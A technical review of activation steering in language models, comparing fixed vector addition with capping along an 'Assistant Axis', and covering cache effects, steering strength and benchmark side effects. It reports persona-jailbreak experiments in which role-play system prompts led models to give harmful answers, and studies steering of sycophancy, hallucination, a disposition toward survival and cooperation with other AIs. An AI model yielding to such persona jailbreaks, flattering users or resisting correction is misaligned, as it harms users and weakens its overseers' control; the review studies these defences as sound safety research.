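The analysis lets the model's width $n$, the number of entries in an activation, grow without limit. Training is "stable" if the edit's contribution to each entry neither diverges nor shrinks to zero as $n$ increases. It is "efficient" if the separate parts of each update also stay at a moderate size, so that $\alpha$ and $v$ both keep learning. For addition, if the entries of $v$ are of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, then $\alpha$ must be of size $\sqrt{n}$. The learning rates must balance in the same way, so that their product doesn't depend on $n$, and the starting values of $\alpha$ and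 $v$ must be no larger in scale than their learning rates. Clamping leads to the same conditions.

Addition and clamping behave differently under badly chosen settings. With addition, the contribution fades if $\alpha$ or $v$ is too small. With clamping, the subtracted term $\hat{v}(\hat{v} \cdot h)$ remains. At the start of training $\hat{v}$ is random, so the products in $\hat{v} \cdot h$ mostly cancel and the term is negligible. Once $\hat{v}$ has lined up with the activations, the products add up to about $\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying by the entries of $\hat{v}$, which are of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, leaves a contribution of moderate size at any width. A clamped edit therefore can't fade to nothing, but it can still blow up if $\alpha v$ grows too large.

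In practice this guarantee made little difference. Bao and colleagues trained vectors to make models mention particular concepts, using many combinations of learning rates and starting sizes, and found "no essential difference" between addition and clamping. They recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less computation, though the savings are tiny. For Llama 2 7B, they estimate that adding a vector to every token increases computation by about 0.00003%, and clamping by about 0.00013%. A floor should take about as much computation as clamping, since it also needs the projection of every token, so computation is not a good reason to choose between these methods.

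The result also has limited relevance to holding a persona. It concerns clamping in both directions, and the guarantee probably doesn't extend to a floor, because a floor adds nothing to tokens above the threshold, so those tokens contribute nothing to training the vector. More importantly, the theory can't be used to set the strength of a vector obtained by subtraction. The Assistant Axis is such a vector, and Bao and colleagues say the strength of these vectors has to be chosen by trial.

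### Later layers can weaken or amplify an edit

The example ends as soon as the projection changes, but the steered activation still has to pass through the rest of the model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows an added vector upward from layer $\ell$. If $F$ is what a layer writes to the residual stream, the steered stream is

$$h^{(\ell)}_\alpha = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v, \qquad h^{(k+1)}_\alpha = h^{(k)}_\alpha + F\big(h^{(k)}_\alpha\big)$$

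After the last layer, the residual stream equals $h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$, where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of what the later layers add. The added vector is still there in full, but $R(\alpha)$ depends on the edit and can include a component that cancels or reinforces $\alpha v$. For instance, if the conversation so far is full of pirate talk, later layers may attend to it and push the stream back toward the pirate persona.

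Later layers can greatly amplify an edit. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) used small language models to compare equal-sized edits that either turned an activation or changed only its length. By the last layer, an edit of size 5.0 had grown to 123.8 if it turned the activation and to 38.9 if it changed the length. Some of that growth may reflect the residual stream getting longer with depth. A plausible cause of the gap between the two kinds of edit is that layers rescale an activation to a standard length before processing it, which absorbs part of any change in length, while attention depends on the angles between vectors.

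Steering mostly turns the activation, which is the kind of edit that grew faster in that experiment. Suppose the activation in the example has length 100 and a projection of 10 onto $v$. Adding 4.65 along $v$ lengthens it by about 0.6% and turns it by about 2.6 degrees.

Amplification also varies by layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures it by nudging an activation by 1% of its length in each of ten random directions and recording how much the model's final next-token scores change per unit of nudge. A high value suggests that steering at that layer will have unpredictable effects. An average move of 0.30 at a sensitive layer could therefore matter more than a larger move at a stable one.

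Blocking an edit's effect in later layers seems to be difficult. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied whether models can detect an added vector. Switching off the five most important attention heads (the units that copy information between tokens) at any single later layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The paper links this to self-repair, in which the rest of a network makes up for a missing part. Self-repair could also work against steering if the network compensates for edits too, but the experiment did not test this.

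### Edits at several layers

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. This would be expected if later layers tend to push the projection back down, because each additional cap can raise it again.

This repetition affects each form of steering differently. Suppose the direction is the same at eight consecutive layers and the layers themselves add nothing along it. Fixed additions then accumulate in the residual stream, so eight pushes of 4.65 add up to 37.2. Applying a floor of 8.65 eight times has the same result as applying it once, because no token is below 8.65 after the first application. The result of gated addition depends on where the token starts. One push takes a token from 4 to 8.65, where the gate turns off, but a token at 2 goes to 6.65 and then to 11.3. A developer can therefore repeat a floor without recalculating its strength, but must lower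 the strength of a fixed addition at each layer as the number of layers increases.

This is an idealization, because real directions change from layer to layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer to improve reasoning, then tracked the change each one caused through later layers. Within a few layers, that change was nearly orthogonal to the later layers' steering vectors. If the Assistant Axis behaved the same way, a floor at one layer would barely change the projections a few layers above, and each floor would act almost independently. The total disturbance would then be closer to the sum of all the edits than to the size of one. Vectors trained for reasoning may be a poor guide, though, since the Assistant Axis comes from the same contrast at every layer and may point in similar directions at neighboring layers.

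### Cached edits stay in the conversation

Attention carries an edit forward to later tokens by means of two vectors that each layer computes for every token, a key and a value. The key helps to determine how much weight later tokens give to this one, and the value is what they take from it. If $a_{tj}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$, and $x_j$ is the value of token $j$, the output of attention is

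$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{tj}\, x_j$$

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains.

Suppose a developer steers the output of layer 50. Layer 51 and every layer above it then compute and cache that token's keys and values from activations that the edit has changed. Those layers read the cached entries when the model processes later tokens, so the edit affects those tokens too. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that this makes ordinary activation steering unstable, because each new token receives a fresh edit and also reads the effects of earlier ones. It instead proposes changing the cached keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) similarly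 multiplies the cached values of chosen tokens by a factor that stays in effect for the rest of the reply.

The compounding is limited because the attention weights add up to 1, so a later token receives an average of the earlier edits, not their sum. If its attention were spread evenly over many ordinary tokens, the average edit to the activations it attends to would be 4.65 for fixed addition, 1.16 for gated addition and 0.30 for the floor at 8.65. This ignores the rescaling before each layer and any change in the attention weights. The average move in the table is therefore also a rough guide to how much steering a later token receives from earlier ones.

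An edit at a single layer can affect later inputs to that layer only through the text. Layers 1 to 50 read only cache entries that they produced themselves, and an edit after layer 50 doesn't change those entries. If the text stays the same, the next token's projection at the steered layer, before the edit, is exactly what it would have been without steering. A cap at one layer can therefore keep measuring the model's underlying drift while correcting it. This doesn't hold with caps at several layers, because edits at the lowest capped layer change the projections at those above.

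Cached edits to the prompt can be enough to steer a model without editing the tokens it generates. Bao and colleagues trained vectors that act only on the first two and last two prompt tokens. On Qwen 2.5 32B, these vectors scored 1.05 out of 2 on a combined measure of mentioning the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, compared with 0.92 for vectors added to every token. The edit to the last prompt token also directly affects the first generated token, but the edits affect later tokens through the cache and the text already written.

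With conditional steering, turning the gate off therefore doesn't remove all of the steering. If the gate is on during turn 6 and off from turn 7, the model still reads the steered keys and values from turn 6 unless the software discards them and reprocesses the transcript without steering. So two experiments with the same formula and threshold can give different results if they handle the cache differently between turns. The leftover steering can be harmful. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) kept the cache throughout 20-turn conversations and found that several steering methods deteriorated, one of them into repetition loops.

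### A small edit can still change the reply

A model chooses its next token from a list of probabilities, and sometimes the top two are almost equal. A tiny edit to an activation can then change which token it picks, and the model generates the rest of its response from different text. Many such changes are harmless, like "useful" in place of "helpful", but others change the answer from yes to no.

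Meek and colleagues use this to argue for selective edits, because if each edit has some chance of causing a side effect, fewer edits mean fewer side effects. Suppose each edited token has an independent 1% chance of causing one. In a reply of 300 ordinary tokens, fixed addition makes 300 edits and has a 95% chance of causing at least one side effect. The floor at 8.65 makes about 75 edits and has a 53% chance. The real gap is probably wider, since the floor's edits are also smaller.

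But over fifteen replies of that length, even the floor makes more than 1,100 edits, and at the same rate at least one side effect is almost certain. Editing only a quarter of the tokens therefore does not keep ordinary behavior unchanged in a long conversation. A gate that stays off for whole conversations can keep it unchanged, if the gate rarely turns on by mistake.

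## Experiments with a fixed vector added at every token

Adding a fixed vector shifts every token's activation by the same amount, whether or not it has drifted. Only experiments can show how much this harms the model's replies. They show that this constant shift can change which character a model plays. They also show damage to the replies, which can occur because the vector's direction carries unwanted traits, because the shift is too large, or because it is applied to tokens that needed no correction. Most experiments don't separate these causes.

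### Pushing along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the Assistant Axis to every token's activation at a middle layer of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They scaled the added vector to the average activation length at that layer, measured on a large set of real chatbot conversations. If the average length is 100, a relative strength of 0.1 adds a vector of length 10. Activation lengths vary between models and layers, so without this scaling the same number could mean a relatively small change to one model's activations and a large change to another's.

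Their first test measured how easily a model stops identifying as an AI. They chose 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, such as *researcher*, *debugger* and *lawyer*, because unsteered models usually accept these roles while still saying that they are AI. Four system prompts per role and five questions, such as "Who are you?", gave 1,000 responses at each steering strength. A judge model classified each response as coming from the assistant, a human character, a nonhuman one (with a name like "AccountBot") or a mystical voice.

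Steering away from the assistant persona made all three models more likely to adopt another identity. Llama did so most often, splitting evenly between human and nonhuman characters. Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman ones, and Qwen tended to invent a human life. When asked its name while playing a debugger, the unsteered Qwen replied that it was Qwen. Steered away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it said it was "C-17", a coder who prays to the god of the code. At extreme settings, Llama and Gemma also became theatrical. For example, Gemma said "I am the gavel" when playing a judge.

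The far end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters, most of them harmless, so it makes sense that it does not represent a villain.

The second test steered the models toward the Assistant persona, the direction needed to hold it. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of a system prompt and a question, covering 44 categories of harm, from an existing set of jailbreaks. Each system prompt assigns the model a character who would be willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question without the character. The judge model agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 responses.

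Steering toward the assistant persona significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model still answered but redirected its answer to something harmless. When Llama played an eco-extremist, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with steering. Steering away from the persona raised the rate of harmful responses slightly, until the steering was strong enough to degrade the text. The jailbreaks already worked so often that the rate had little room to rise.

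This is better causal evidence than the two-turn role experiment, because the prompt stayed the same and only the activations changed.

Not all of the redirected answers are good. Asked in the role of a hacker about evading detection on unsecured systems, Qwen recommended strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, which is harmless mainly because it answers a different question. When steered Gemma was given a prompt about self-harm as protest, one reply still included the statement that drastic measures are sometimes necessary, before a suggestion to seek help. Every prompt in the test assigned a harmful character, so the results don't show how the same steering affects harmless role-play.

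Lu and colleagues' experiments on base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training, suggest what else the axis affects. They took the axis from the finished chatbots and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed phrases like "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The characters also became more agreeable, but Gemma's were less often energetic or enthusiastic, and Llama's were less often creative or curious. If these associations survive post-training, adding the vector at every token could make a chatbot duller in conversations that needed no correction.

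### Suppressing a trait during use or during training

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues extracted vectors for unwanted traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). A developer can subtract one of these vectors at every token while the model is in use, or add it during fine-tuning (further training on new data) and stop adding it afterwards. The second method is called preventative steering.

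Adding a vector for a bad trait during training can help prevent the model from acquiring that trait. For example, new training data might reward the model for hallucinating. If the added vector already makes the model hallucinate, training changes the weights less to produce that behavior. Much of the hallucination then disappears when the developer removes the vector.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the two approaches while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. They trained it on 20 rephrasings of each fact. This raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model more willing to hallucinate. They then steered at all layers and found the strength at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level:

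| Method | Strength needed | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 93% |
| Subtracting the vector during use | 2.0 | 37% |
| Adding the vector during training | 1.25 | 79% |

Subtraction during use also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while preventative steering preserved it.

Chen and Arditi suggest that the two problems occur together because the model treats new facts and hallucinations alike, since it would not previously have stated either. If so, a vector that suppresses hallucination will also suppress some true facts, however carefully a developer sets its strength. Steering at every layer probably made things worse, since fixed additions accumulate.

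An outside audit found less damage to the text from steering at a single layer. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both traits fell below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40% at the highest strength. These results don't contradict the earlier one, because the researchers didn't measure MMLU for steering during use, and they steered the original models, which hadn't learned the traits from new data.

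The audit's main concern was preventative steering, where the usual checks did not detect a large change in the models' readiness to refuse harmful requests. Coherence held up, and MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed. But after fine-tuning on hallucination data, 61% to 91% of attacks from the standard HarmBench set succeeded without steering, compared with 4% to 22% under the strongest preventative steering. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three models, so the vector affected refusal far more than the trait it was supposed to control.

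That side effect is welcome, and part of it may come from the vector counteracting damage that the training data did to refusal. With the sycophancy vector, however, successful attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and in the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests on a different test rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be noise.

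Preventative steering protects a model from what it would otherwise learn in training. These experiments don't show that it prevents drift caused by a user's messages, so it isn't really a competing method for holding a persona through a conversation. The results for subtracting the vector during use are more relevant, and they suggest that constant steering can make the model lose knowledge it had just acquired.

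### How hard is too hard?

Stronger steering increases the target behavior only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits and personas such as pirates and Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. The target behavior peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths.

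The peak score depended on the behavior. Steering matched or slightly beat an ordinary written instruction for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100), but did much worse for stock characters like pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and worst for public figures. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone. This is mildly encouraging for the assistant persona, since the model can already produce that persona.

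*How Far Can You Steer?*, a November 2026 study by Deepanshu Raj, is the most careful attempt to find a safe range. Raj tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to survive, preferring immediate rewards and cooperating with other AIs. Raj pushed each behavior up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases.

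For each case, Raj first chose the layer where steering worked best. He then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and kept the most effective one that stayed within a budget for lost ability. The budget covered three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). If $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy on test $k$ at strength $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the rule was

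$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$$

A setting therefore had to look safe on the worst of the three tests, even after allowing for sampling error. If no push qualified, the strength was zero. Raj then froze the choice and repeated the measurements on new questions:

| Budget | Cases with a usable push, out of 56 | Still effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
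| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Failures at the strictest budget came almost entirely from lost ability. Of the 24 pushes, 23 still changed the behavior, but only 9 kept the loss of ability within one point. Across all selected settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points on average, nearly the same as during selection. The change in behavior therefore carried over to new questions more reliably than the small loss of ability seen during selection.

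The result for the 1-point budget is probably too pessimistic, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering flipped 8% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The true loss would be zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval would still be more than a point below zero, so the setting would fail.

The study is too optimistic in another respect, because its budget covers only three tests. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each of the 56 cases used just 64 problems, so only 14 showed a clear decline individually. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decline tended to be greater when the added vector was larger relative to the typical activation (rank correlation 0.82).

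Steering was even less reliable in free-form replies. Sycophancy changed as intended, with average scores on a 0 to 4 scale of 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering toward it. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the steering was toward it or against it. In a few cases Llama 3.1 never finished its reply, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A vector that reliably changes multiple-choice answers may therefore have a quite different effect in conversation, where a persona has to hold.

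A strength that is safe in one model or setting may not be safe in another. Raj found that the best layers were later in Qwen than in the other models, and that the test that limited steering strength varied by model. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a fixed vector for cognitive biases worked in an ordinary chatbot but did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained for reasoning. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers set strengths almost entirely in single-turn chat, although many of these models now work as agents that use tools.

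### Steering four tokens instead of all of them

Bao and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from steering so many tokens. They measured what vectors added everywhere and their prompt-only vectors, which edit just four tokens, did to skills unrelated to the steering. The vectors made models bring a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their replies, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 concepts. Accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems was:

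| Model | Unsteered | Written instruction | Vector at every token | Vector at four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 61.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

Steering at every token left the models almost unable to do arithmetic. Steering at four tokens still lowered their arithmetic scores by 19 to 29 points, while a written instruction usually lowered them much less. The difference between the steering methods was smaller on general knowledge, where Qwen's score fell from 74.0% to 41.1% with steering at every token and to 58.4% with the prompt-only vector.

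This is partly because the prompt-only vectors had a weaker effect. On the same mathematics problems, which came with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token vectors steered the two Gemma models less strongly than the vectors added at every token did. That doesn't explain the results for Qwen, whose prompt-only vectors scored higher on the combined measure of steering and quality (1.04 against 0.75 out of 2) and preserved far more skill.

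Bao and colleagues reduced the every-token vectors to 80% and 50% of their strength and also attacked all the methods with prompts that told the model to avoid the concept. The weakened vectors still had a worse trade-off between preserving the model's skills and resisting the attack than vectors added only to the prompt. At full strength, however, some of the every-token vectors resisted the attack better than any other method. This result is relevant to persona jailbreaks, which also instruct the model to act against the steering.

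These results may not carry over directly to the Assistant Axis. Making a model mention a bridge in an arithmetic answer is bound to interfere with the arithmetic, but making it sound like an assistant may not. Bao and colleagues trained the two kinds of vectors separately and found that they work through different mechanisms, so a developer can't simply apply a vector made by subtraction to fewer tokens. Their prompts were also far shorter than a long conversation, in which the four steered tokens might be many turns back unless the software steered each new message.

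### Which part of the push does the damage?

To separate the possible causes, an experiment would have to change only one of the direction, the strength and the choice of tokens at a time. The evidence on direction is fairly good. When Raj replaced each vector with random ones of the same length, the average effect on the target behavior almost vanished. He also found that the angle between two behaviors' vectors weakly predicted which way steering one would move the other (a correlation of 0.29), but essentially did not predict how far. A developer therefore can't rule out side effects by checking that the Assistant Axis is nearly at right angles to, say, a creativity vector.

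In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that side effects depend on the vector's direction. They compared 23 ways of controlling a model and noticed that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't aimed at. Reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss, which shouldn't happen if any small disturbance had the same effect.

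Their comparison also included methods that vary the strength from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had measured what a written instruction does to a model's activations and found that it changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They designed a method to imitate this:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, so the activation itself determines how hard the push is, and some tokens get none.

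Several of the methods, tested on Gemma 2 2B with concepts like Bao and colleagues', are worth setting side by side. All the numbers are changes on a scale from 0 to 2, at the strength that gave each method its best combined score:

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed vector from subtraction | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
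| Fixed vector from training | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Token-by-token strength, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Token-by-token strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The trained vector has more than twice the effect of the one computed by subtraction, with only a third more loss of fluency, so a better direction helps. This is a concern for the Assistant Axis, which is also computed by subtraction. But the vectors in this test each came from 72 pairs of responses, and Lu and colleagues averaged over far more. Bas and Novak found that, for a vegan persona, using more examples let them steer more strongly before quality collapsed.

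At a single layer, varying the steering strength by token gave almost the same balance of gains and losses as a fixed trained vector. The version that steers all layers did much better, but it differs from the fixed vector in several ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to leaving some tokens unsteered.

The effect of steering also depends on where the vector is added. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tests five locations in two small models and reports that suppressing a trait through selected attention heads consistently preserved MMLU scores better than the alternatives. Some of the harm attributed to adding a constant vector may therefore come from adding it to the whole residual stream.

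The missing experiment for the Assistant Axis would add the same vector at the same strength, but only at tokens whose projection is not already normal. If mathematics, tone and harmless role-play then recovered while jailbreaks stayed rare, the damage would have come mainly from unnecessary steering. If they did not recover, the axis itself would more likely be the problem.

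## Experiments with capping along the Assistant Axis

Capping leaves a token's activation unchanged when its projection onto the Assistant Axis is already high enough. Lu and colleagues tested capping in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by about half, with no clear loss on four benchmarks. These results are good, but they don't show that capping works better than fixed addition. The cap also probably changes far more ordinary tokens than people assume.

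### Setting the threshold

To set a cap, a developer needs to know which projections are typical. To find out, Lu and colleagues reused the 912,000 responses per model that they had generated while mapping personas. The 275 roles account for 330,000 of these. Most of the rest probably come from a parallel experiment on 240 character traits, such as *acerbic* and *methodical*, in which prompts told the model to show a trait or avoid it. At 2,400 responses per trait, that adds 576,000. Less than 1% of all the responses came from the default assistant.

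The researchers projected these responses onto the axis and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving skills. It is also roughly the average for assistant responses, so in effect the cap keeps every token's projection at or above the assistant's typical value.

Lu and colleagues probably counted percentiles from the assistant end of the axis, so that a quarter of the responses lie above the threshold and three quarters below. The axis points toward the assistant, and more than a third of the sample is role-play, most of which should lie below the average assistant response. Counting up from the bottom, that average should therefore rank well above the 25th percentile. Elsewhere they call the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the 25th, which makes sense only if they counted from the assistant end. The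 instructions released with their code also describe capping as a way to stop activations from exceeding a threshold, which would fit software that measures projections along the reversed axis.

Anyone rebuilding the method should first check whether the 25th percentile is counted from the top or the bottom, because a floor counted from the bottom would be much lower and would act much less often.

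The percentile also depends on what is in the sample. If the sample had more poets and ghosts and fewer methodical characters, the average assistant response might sit at the 5th percentile from the top, and a cap at the 25th would be looser than intended. Setting the threshold at the average assistant response is therefore a safer rule for a new model than using the 25th percentile.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) calibrates a floor in a way that depends less on the mix. It records one set of values when the model describes a concept in coherent English and another when the model acts the concept out, then puts the floor midway between the tails of the two distributions. (It uses the cosine similarity to the direction instead of the projection, so the length of the activation doesn't matter.)

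For the assistant persona, suppose ordinary tokens have a mean projection of 10, role-play tokens have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest 5% of ordinary tokens fall below 6.7, and the highest 5% of role-play tokens lie above 7.3. A floor midway between those values, at 7, would edit about 7% of ordinary tokens and miss about 7% of role-play tokens. A floor at the ordinary mean would miss almost no role-play tokens and push them further, but it would also edit half of the ordinary tokens. Meek and colleagues report the same tradeoff in their experiments, where thresholds with a stronger effect also had a larger footprint.

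### Searching for the layers

Lu and colleagues computed a separate axis for each layer and capped blocks of adjacent layers. In Qwen they tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers, moving the block two layers at a time. In Llama they tried blocks of 8, 16 and 24 layers, moving the block four layers at a time. Covering each model's full depth at all four percentiles would take about 340 settings in Qwen and 200 in Llama.

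They then scored each setting on two scales. One was the percentage change in harmful replies to 1,100 persona jailbreaks, drawn from the same collection they had used to test fixed addition. The other combined the percentage changes on four benchmarks:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions exactly
- MMLU Pro, 1,400 sampled questions on general knowledge
- GSM8K, 1,000 sampled mathematics problems
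- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence, included because the researchers suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills"

Plotting one scale against the other gives a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. A setting is on the frontier if no other setting does better on one scale without doing worse on the other.

The chosen settings were:

| Model | Capped layers | Share of all layers | Threshold |
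|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 of 64 | 12.5% | 25th percentile |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 of 80 | 20% | 25th percentile |

The released files label these "layers_46:54-p0.25" and "layers_56:72-p0.25", where the capped range excludes the second layer number. There is no recommended setting for Gemma.

Combining the benchmarks into one number makes the search manageable, but a gain on one test can hide a loss on another. A setting that improved mathematics by 3% and reduced emotional intelligence by 3% would look harmless. Raj used a much stricter rule for fixed vectors, judging each setting by its worst test and allowing for sampling error. Lu and colleagues also plotted the four scores separately for the final settings, so a large hidden loss is unlikely in those settings.

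They don't explain why capping needed several layers when fixed addition reduced harmful replies at just one. The reason may be that later layers lower the projection again. Fixed addition can raise a token's projection well above its usual value, so some of the increase would remain, but a cap raises it only to the threshold, so any later reduction would take it back below.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The narrowest blocks in the search were four layers in Qwen and eight in Llama, so the published trade-off curves don't show how badly a cap on a single layer performs.

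### By how much did harmful replies fall?

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by "nearly 60%" without affecting performance. Anthropic, in its own summary of the work, puts the reduction at "roughly 50%". The underlying rates appear in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI:

| Test | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
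|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks | 83% → 41% | 65% → 33% |
| GSM8K | 81% → 83% | about level or better |
| EQ-Bench | about level or better | 83.1 → 84.1 |
| IFEval | about level or better | about level or better |
| MMLU Pro | about level or better | about level or better |

Lu and colleagues present the benchmark results as a bar chart, without a table of scores. The article gives exact numbers for only two of the eight results and describes the others as maintained or occasionally improved.

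These rates support Anthropic's figure, since harmful replies fell by 51% in Qwen and 49% in Llama. The falls were 42 and 32 percentage points, so that measure doesn't give 60 either. The 60% figure might come from another point on the trade-off curve, because the final settings also had to reduce harm consistently in a few replayed conversations. But the caption of the paper's results chart attributes the 60% to the final settings, so the discrepancy remains and "about half" is the safer figure to quote.

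Cutting harmful answers by half is a large effect, far beyond what sampling error could produce with 1,100 prompts. But the capped models were still at least seven times as likely to give harmful answers when a persona prompt was present as the models were when they received the same kind of question without a persona, where the rate was at most 4.5%. Keeping the projection at the assistant's typical level therefore restores only part of the assistant's behavior, even on the prompts the researchers used to choose the cap.

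### Are the benchmark gains real?

The two-point gain in the mathematics score probably doesn't reflect a real improvement, or at least there is little reason to think it does. On 1,000 problems, a score of 81% has a sampling error of a little over one point, so a gain of that size could easily be luck. Lu and colleagues also chose the setting from many candidates partly because its benchmark scores were high, which tends to exaggerate the gain, and they don't describe checking it on a separate set of problems.

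When the researchers ran some of their evaluations with vLLM, a faster library for running language models, scores were 2% to 3% lower than with the library they had used before. That difference is about as large as Qwen's gain in mathematics, which was 2.5% of its original score.

None of this suggests a hidden loss. Losses as large as those that fixed vectors caused in some earlier experiments would have been obvious, and there were none. Four benchmarks are not enough to support Anthropic's statement that capping works while "fully preserving" the models' capabilities, but any damage to the skills those benchmarks cover seems to be small.

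The bigger gap is that none of the four benchmarks asks the model to play a harmless character or write a story in a particular voice. Those kinds of request lower the projection, so the cap acts on them more strongly, and users would notice the damage there first. The benchmarks instead test mathematics, knowledge and formatting instructions. Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks and technical questions keep a model close to the assistant, so the cap should have relatively little to correct on these benchmarks.

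### How often does the cap act?

The chosen threshold lies near the assistant's average projection, so about half of ordinary tokens probably fall below it at any one layer. This casts doubt on Anthropic's description of capping as a "light-touch intervention" that acts only when activations drift beyond a normal range and leaves most behavior untouched.

Capping several layers increases the share of tokens that are edited at least once, because a token goes unedited only if its projection is above the threshold at every capped layer. With the threshold at each of Qwen's eight capped layers set to that layer's average, half of the tokens would go unedited if each token's relative position were the same at every layer, and one in 256 would if the layers were independent. Projections at neighboring layers should be closely correlated, so the unedited share is probably closer to half. With normally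 distributed projections and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers, about 32% of ordinary tokens would go unedited and 68% would receive at least one edit.

Lu and colleagues don't report the real share. They calibrated the cap on whole responses, apparently with one average projection for each, while the cap acts on individual tokens, so the percentile itself doesn't reveal it. Several things could move it away from half:

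- In Qwen, Yoo and colleagues found that the average default response in English lies above the released threshold, when averaged over the eight capped layers. That would make the share for English somewhat lower. The averages for all 30 other languages they tested lie below it.
- The calibration questions mostly ask for opinions and advice. Replies about code may project higher and need fewer edits, while replies to a distressed user may need more.
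- In the evaluations, Lu and colleagues capped every token, which would include the system prompt and the user's message. The calibration used only the model's responses, so the share of prompt tokens below the threshold could be quite different.

The edits would be easy to count, because the software already compares each projection with the threshold and would only need to record the result. Lu and colleagues also had a suitable sample of 18,777 assistant responses from real chatbot conversations, which they used to measure how much of the variation in activations their persona components explain.

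Even if the cap changes activations at most tokens in an ordinary conversation, it wouldn't necessarily do harm, since many of the edits would be small. The benchmark results suggest that models tolerate these edits well on bounded tasks. But for a developer who needs ordinary replies to stay exactly as they were, only the share of tokens affected matters.

### No matched comparison with fixed addition

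Lu and colleagues compare capping with an unsteered model, but not with fixed addition at equal effect. They tested fixed addition on persona jailbreaks without reporting how it affected the four benchmarks. Anthropic describes capping as "similarly effective" at reducing jailbreaks, but these experiments don't measure how much constant steering along the Assistant Axis would hurt capabilities.

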